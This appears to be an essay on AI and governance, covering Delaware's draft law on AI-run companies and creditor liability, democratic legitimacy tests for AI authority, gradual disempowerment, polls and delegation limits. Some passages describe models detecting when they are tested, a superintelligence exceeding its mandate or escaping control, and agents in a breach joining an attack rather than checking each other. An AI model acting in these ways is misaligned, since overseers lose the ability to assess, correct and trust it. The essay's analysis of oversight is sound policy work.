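3. The victims also point out that the parent must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised. With liabilities of $5 million and a minimum of, say, $500,000, the AIC needs assets of more than $5.5 million, so the parent owes it over $4.5 million. The draft lets creditors enforce this duty.
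4. The parent replies that under another section it is not liable for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", merely because it is the member.

The third and fourth steps conflict. The shield protects the parent from very little if creditors can always enforce the duty to add money, but if the shield blocks them, victims can't rely on that duty when they need it most. The parent might also dissolve the AIC at once, because a section on dissolved companies limits what creditors can collect from a member to the assets that member received after the dissolution. In this case, the parent would have received nothing. The victims could answer that the parent already owed the money before the dissolution, and a judge would have to decide.

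| Who uses the agent | Who pays | What the victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| The parent, in its own business | The parent | $5 million |
| An ordinary subsidiary with $1 million | Usually only the subsidiary | $1 million |
| An AIC with $1 million, if the shield wins | The AIC | $1 million |
| An AIC with $1 million, if the duty to add money wins | The AIC and the parent | $5 million |

Zeberkiewicz compared the AIC's shield to that of "any limited liability company", which is a fair but limited comparison. Delaware already lets the bakery put the agent in an ordinary subsidiary, which needs no minimum capital and could hold $10,000 instead of $1 million. Its courts rarely make owners pay a company's debts unless there was fraud or a similar injustice. So, on paper, victims of an AIC would usually be at least as well off as victims of an ordinary subsidiary.

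But an ordinary subsidiary has human managers, who can be personally liable if they carelessly approve a bad shipment. Limited liability is also usually justified as a way to encourage people to invest in companies whose managers they cannot supervise. That justification is weaker for an AIC, because its single member chooses the manager and can retrain it. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker also considers the liability shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

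Delaware could fix most of this by making liability insurance mandatory, which the draft currently leaves optional. With $5 million of cover, the insurer would pay the victims in full and the bakery could keep its shield. Legislators should still specify whether the shield or the duty to add money takes priority, in case the damage exceeds the cover.

### The reaction to Delaware's plan

Supporters argue that AI-run business is coming anyway. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that has run a small shop in San Francisco as an experiment since April 2026, choosing stock, setting prices and hiring staff. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a legal home in the United States, such businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

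That is a reason to offer careful businesses a legal option, but it would do little about careless ones. The sandbox is voluntary, and someone who wants to avoid courts will not join a program that requires keeping a log for the Secretary of State. The trial could still teach regulators something about how AI agents behave in business. However, the draft exempts the records companies submit from public-records requests, so outsiders would depend mainly on what the committee chose to publish.

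The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) criticises a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the sandbox promoted it alongside the founder of Norm Ai, the company helping to build it. Norm Ai could gain customers if every AIC needed compliance software. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members, set the minimum capital and decide when to suspend a company. In 2025 Delaware News, the state's news service, quoted Patibanda-Sanchez telling AI developers that "Delaware is where you want to be".

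Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. The trial itself would earn little, since each AIC would pay $1,000 a year and even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million. The state has a larger incentive to judge the trial a success and make AICs permanent. This doesn't prove that the plan is bad, but somebody outside the Secretary of State's office should set the minimum capital and evaluate the results.

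On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the plan, including details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer was concerned that owners and investors could escape liability for harmful acts. TechSpot reports that he also warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office replied that it was reviewing the letter.

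Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### Whether a ban would stop a company formed elsewhere

A ban on AI personhood would probably not stop an AIC. If Delaware passes its bill and an AIC starts selling flour in Idaho, the legal person would be the company, and the AI agent would only manage it. Idaho's law denies personhood to the AI, not to the company. The AI Frontiers article likewise notes that the exclusion laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation.

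The Ohio bill's ban on AI systems holding corporate office comes closer to covering an AIC, but it might apply only to companies formed in Ohio. American courts normally use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who may manage it and whether its owners must pay its debts, so an Ohio court would usually apply Delaware law to both questions. It could still apply Ohio law to harm the AIC caused. For example, an Ohio family that fell ill from the flour could sue the AIC there, but might be able to collect only what the AIC owned.

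A state that wanted to keep AI-run companies out would have to write a different law. It could require every company doing business in the state, wherever it was formed, to name a human with the power to overrule and stop its AI agent, and to carry insurance for harm the agent might cause. States can set conditions for outside companies that do local business, though the Constitution limits their power to obstruct interstate trade. An AIC could comply by naming someone at its parent company, so the law could keep a human in charge without banning AICs.

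Foreign companies could be harder to hold accountable. According to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a company with no human owner or director. An American victim might win a judgment against such a company but find no person to pursue and no assets in the United States. Requiring proof of insurance before the company could open an American bank account would help, but only if the company needed an account there.

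## What a democracy may hand over to AI systems

A government that lets an AI system set taxes, grant parole or write regulations gives that system power over people who cannot opt out. Citizens delegate this power to their government, so a democracy has to decide how much of it officials may pass on to a system they cannot fully assess.

Democracies already delegate power to unelected bodies, such as courts, food safety agencies and central banks. These bodies usually know more about their subject than legislators do, which is why legislators set them up. The arrangement works because a legislature can watch what the body does, judge the results and take the power back. Rost warns that a superintelligence could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

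### Four views of the right to rule

The philosopher John Rawls held that governments must justify their most important decisions through "public reason", meaning reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A state would fail this test if it took away prisoners' right to vote because a sacred text required it. It would also fail if it did so because an AI system had recommended it for reasons nobody could follow, even if the decision was a good one.

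Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still not free, because the master could start giving orders at any time. By the same reasoning, an AI system that citizens could not challenge or overrule would dominate them, however well it treated them.

Joseph Raz's "service conception" makes it easier to justify deferring to experts. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, walkers crossing the quicksands of Morecambe Bay in England follow an official guide. They don't need to know how the guide finds a safe route, because they can see that earlier groups came back.

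David Estlund argues that expertise does not confer authority. A doctor may be right that a patient should stop drinking, but that does not entitle the doctor to lock up the patient's wine. Likewise, if an AI system were proven to write better laws than a parliament, that alone would not give it the right to write them.

Rost considers Raz's view the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, but it works only where people can judge the system's record for themselves. Drivers can time their own journeys, so an AI system that controls traffic lights could earn their trust. A system that ran foreign policy would be much harder to judge, since nobody can know what would have happened under a different policy.

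### Six tests for a central bank and a superintelligence

Rost turns these ideas, and others from political theory and AI safety, into six tests. An arrangement that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost applies only the accountability test to central banks, but the other five are easy to apply to one, such as the Bank of England.

| Test | Central bank | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
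| Legitimacy: can it justify its decisions to the people they bind? | Mostly: it publishes reasons that outside economists can check | Fails: citizens could not follow its reasons |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face consequences? | Yes: governors answer to a parliamentary committee, and ministers choose their successors | Doubtful: legislators could not judge its explanations |
| Corrigibility: can people correct or stop it? | Yes: Parliament can change its powers | Doubtful: it would have to accept limits it could overcome |
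| Non-domination: can people challenge and overrule it? | Mostly: voters can elect a Parliament that will | Fails: the right to overrule it might be useless in practice |
| Subsidiarity: does it hold only the powers that lower levels of government cannot use well? | Yes: it has a narrow job | Fails: it would do almost everything better, so its job would tend to grow |
| Resilience: do other institutions keep working if it fails? | Partly: a failure would be serious, but ministers could step in | Fails: too much would depend on one system |

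Rost generously assumes that the superintelligence tries to do its job, which covers one defined area, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Rost also assumes that people have a legal right to override it and that its mandate ends unless they renew it. Even then, it fails four of the six tests, and it passes the other two only if researchers solve open technical problems.

Subsidiarity could fail in three ways. Legislators might keep giving an AI system more work because it did its first job well. The system might exceed its mandate in a crisis, and legislators might approve afterwards because the action worked. Or the limits of its job might be unclear, as when a system that manages the water supply needs some control over what farmers plant.

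### Why the checks fail together

The checks on a central bank are fairly independent of one another. If the bank's published reasons are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and shoppers can still see what is happening to prices. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%, people could notice it without any training in economics.

With a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on people's ability to evaluate it independently. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose three checks each miss a serious mistake one time in five:

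- If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.
- If all three rely on the same analysts, they all miss it whenever the analysts do, which is 20% of the time.

A fourth committee would not help if it relied on the same analysts. Rost adds that the AI system could also anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

### Secret reasons and reasons nobody could follow

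Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack access to a system's reasoning or the tools to interpret it, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow the reasoning even with full access.

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, but in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers. If the company had published the method, any statistician could have checked it, so a disclosure law would have solved much of the problem of opacity.

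No disclosure law would help with an incomprehensible system. But Rost concedes that a superintelligence might be merely opaque, in which case better tools for interpreting AI could fix the failure on legitimacy.

People can also check some answers that they could never have found. Working out which two numbers multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, a council could accept a bus timetable from an AI system whose method nobody understands, because passengers can see whether the buses connect. This supports Rost's suggestion to confine such systems to areas where people can judge the results.

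### Whether the tests guarantee their own result

An obvious objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, so something defined as beyond human understanding could hardly have passed them.

Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do well on accountability, while sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests are not biased against institutions in general, but it doesn't answer the objection for legitimacy, where the failure follows almost directly from the definition of the system.

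Rost's second reply is better. Rost acknowledges the framework's democratic commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the proposal or the theory is at fault. Political theorists never had to say what justification means when citizens cannot follow the reasons, because every ruler so far has been human. The conclusion depends on the democratic commitments, so someone who cares only about good outcomes could reject the tests, but would still need a way to tell whether the outcomes were good.

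### How existing arrangements score

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the tests to six existing arrangements. Only one, sentencing tools, gives software a part in exercising public power. Four others are ways of overseeing AI, and the sixth is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose nuclear inspections people often propose as a model for such oversight.

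| Arrangement | Strong on | Adequate on | Strained on | Failing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Accountability, corrigibility | Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity | Resilience | None |
| EU AI Act | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | None |
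| IAEA nuclear inspections | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, resilience | Corrigibility, non-domination | None |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | None | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | None | None | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

The Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices, does best at correction because its officials can order a recall without understanding how a device works. Britain's institute fails at correction because it cannot compel companies to act. The ability to correct an AI system therefore seems to depend more on legal powers than on the capability gap, which is encouraging for legislators.

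Legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently, perhaps because they require people to understand what a system is doing. But one person made all the ratings, and the most capable AI in the sample also has the weakest rules. Rost acknowledges that six cases are too few to tell whether capability or weak rules explain the strain.

Better laws would not remove the risk that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Rost cites research in which advanced models detected with close to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. A regulator could have full access to such a model and still not know how it would behave outside the test. IAEA inspectors do not face this problem with uranium, whose properties are the same whether or not it is being inspected.

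### How people could give control away gradually

People could also lose control of a government without deciding to put an AI system in charge. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system draft its letters. The letters are good, so a year later the office has the system recommend decisions, which officials approve. The officials agree with 99 recommendations out of 100, so the office stops reviewing routine cases and does not replace staff who retire. Ten years later the minister can still legally overrule the system, but nobody in the office knows how to assess a claim.

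*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen across a whole society. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI systems did their work, the state would lose that reason, even if every system did exactly what it was told.

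Individual income and payroll taxes provide about four-fifths of American federal revenue. If most federal revenue came from AI companies' profits instead, the government would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often give their people little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries should strengthen their democratic institutions before the AI revenue arrives.

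Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Competition also adds pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a company or country that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose to one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI agents working alone. Such teams could win even if their work no longer reflected human values.

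*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this kind of dependence from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. The benefits office could still hire and train new staff, but this would be much harder if the only people able to train them had died, or if the AI system also controlled the hiring.

### Criticisms of the gradual scenario

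The most detailed criticism, the forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people would still own the AI companies after wages disappeared, so the income would go to shareholders. Presidents and company heads could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have every reason to prevent it. A few people would therefore probably end up with nearly all the power, unless the AI systems were misaligned, which is a more familiar danger. The post guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of these outcomes.

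This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It is less reassuring to an ordinary voter, who would have no say under either a machine or a small group of shareholders.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the state from building gold statues for AI gods while people starved. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that even perfectly loyal AI advisers might not solve problems that require cooperation. For example, advisers to rival states might fail to end an arms race because each state could fear that a complicated deal would eventually leave it powerless. The author is unsure about this, and neither side has much evidence.

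The critical post also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That works when people remain able to respond, but the benefits office would become less able to do so every year. The post is more persuasive when it points out that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-behaved AI could be a grave mistake. If a system reliably sent ambulances to the right place faster than human dispatchers did, keeping the humans in charge would lead to avoidable deaths.

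Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 but lost, while Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Countries also regulate AI and protect workers differently, so they are unlikely to all follow the same path. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run police could stop protests before they had any effect. Resistance is therefore more likely to work while governments still need people to carry out their orders.

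### Who could consent to superintelligence

Building superintelligence would be a much larger delegation than any of these if people could not reverse it. Developers can consent to risks for themselves but not for other people. The US Congress could authorise a project on behalf of Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. A treaty would cover more people, although some of the governments signing it would not be democracies. Requiring everyone to agree would give each of eight billion people a veto.

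People must also be able to withdraw their consent. Voters who dislike a tax can elect a new government, but they could not vote out a superintelligence that had escaped human control. John Stuart Mill argued that people's freedom does not include selling themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified the choice. A referendum that approved a permanent loss of control would have the same problem, and it would also bind children who had no vote. So a democracy could legitimately approve only a project that people could still stop.

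### What the polls found

Recent American polls show support for slowing and regulating AI, but the results depend heavily on what the pollsters asked. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

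AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, and made them choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Safety standards or an outright ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

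A campaigner could use the last row to claim that most voters want a ban, while an AI company could use the second row to claim that they reject one. Voters seem to want rules, and many would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules.

Other polls fit this reading. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, September 2026) reported as its main finding that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People could hold both views, since most AI is not superintelligent.

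Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards". That wording invites agreement, and the institute campaigns on the issue. Answering a pollster is also not the same as giving consent. None of these questions was about whether people would accept a particular risk in return for a particular benefit, and people outside the United States were not polled.

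### What citizens' assemblies can add

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. In 2016, Ireland's parliament set one up with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on abortion, which politicians had avoided for years, and 64% voted to allow it whatever the woman's reason. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

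An assembly on superintelligence could consider questions that polls handle badly, such as how large a risk would be acceptable and what evidence of control would be enough. But whoever chose the experts could influence the result, and 99 people cannot consent on behalf of millions. Ireland handled this well by letting the assembly advise, the parliament draft a question and the whole electorate decide.

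Doing this worldwide would be harder. In 2021, organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from around the world by lottery, but the assembly had no formal role in the UN negotiations. A similar body for AI could show governments what informed people from different countries thought, though it could not authorise anything.

### California's plan to keep lawmaking human

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, plans to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," Krell told NPR (*A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used*, 2026). Two-thirds of each house would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters.

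Legislators could still use AI to do research, compare laws and help with drafting. Some already do. In 2024, an Arizona state representative used ChatGPT to write part of a law on political deepfakes. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgement in creating it. Krell has not explained who would decide whether that had happened, or how.

The gap could cause serious legal trouble. If a factory owner fined under a new pollution law learned that a legislator's office had drafted it with a chatbot, the owner's lawyers could demand the chat records and argue that the legislator never really made a decision. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule would need to be precise about what people may not use. Lobbyists also write bills that legislators adopt almost unchanged, and nobody proposes to strike those laws down.

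The worry behind the amendment is still reasonable. Calo fears that legislators who rely on AI may never learn to write laws, which would make them less able to notice a bad clause. A better rule might require a bill's sponsor to explain and defend each section in public before the vote, without an AI assistant. This would test whether the sponsor understood the bill, however it was drafted, and nobody would need to examine old chat records.

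The amendment would also cover only the legislature. Most people deal more often with the agencies that pay benefits and issue licences, and those agencies could still let AI systems decide cases.

### Limits on what agencies may delegate

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws lessons from administrative law, the rules that govern how American agencies use the powers Congress gives them. It recommends delegating only for specific and limited purposes, reserving some decisions for people, requiring AI systems to give reasons and letting the public take part in making the rules. A legislature might let only people decide whether to imprison someone, take a child into care or start a war.

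For less serious decisions, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) explains that citizens still need someone who can give understandable reasons, take responsibility and reconsider the decision. Without this, even correct decisions look arbitrary. If an AI system stops a family's housing benefit, the family should therefore receive an explanation, the name of the official responsible and an appeal to someone who can restore the payment.

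The FDA offers a model for governing systems that change over time. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a defined set of changes to an AI device, and any other change may need a new review. Similarly, a benefits agency could let its AI system improve how it reads handwriting but require new approval for any change to how it decides who qualifies.

None of this works if the agency can no longer do the job without AI. Suppose a council could save £400,000 a year by replacing ten officials with an AI system, and keeping three of them practised in the work would cost £150,000 a year. The council would still save £250,000, but it would face pressure in every budget to cut those three posts. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. A legislature could make the posts harder to cut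 by requiring the council to run the service without AI for one week a year.

### Dividing power among several institutions

Constitutions traditionally protect people from a powerful ruler by dividing power. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes applying this approach to AI. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and argues that each of the four should check the others. This does not require making AI systems legal persons.

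The proposal draws attention to influence that laws about products can miss, such as an AI system's power over what millions of people read. But the comparison with a constitution has a weakness, because presidents and legislators may check each other only by virtue of the authority voters gave them. Nobody has elected an AI system, so it should not gain a right to check elected officials merely because it has become powerful. It would be safer to let AI systems advise the institutions that check each other, while people keep the authority.

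A democracy could also divide the work among several AI systems. Rost suggests that systems with different goals could check each other, which would reduce the danger of depending on only one. They might also make hard decisions easier to judge. A minister who could not find the flaw in a budget might understand it once a second system pointed it out.

Using several AI systems to check each other provides little protection if they make the same mistakes or cooperate against their overseers. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, most of the OpenAI agents joined the attack instead of restraining each other. For such checks to work, a government would need models from different developers, tests of whether they report each other's errors, and limits on how they communicate.
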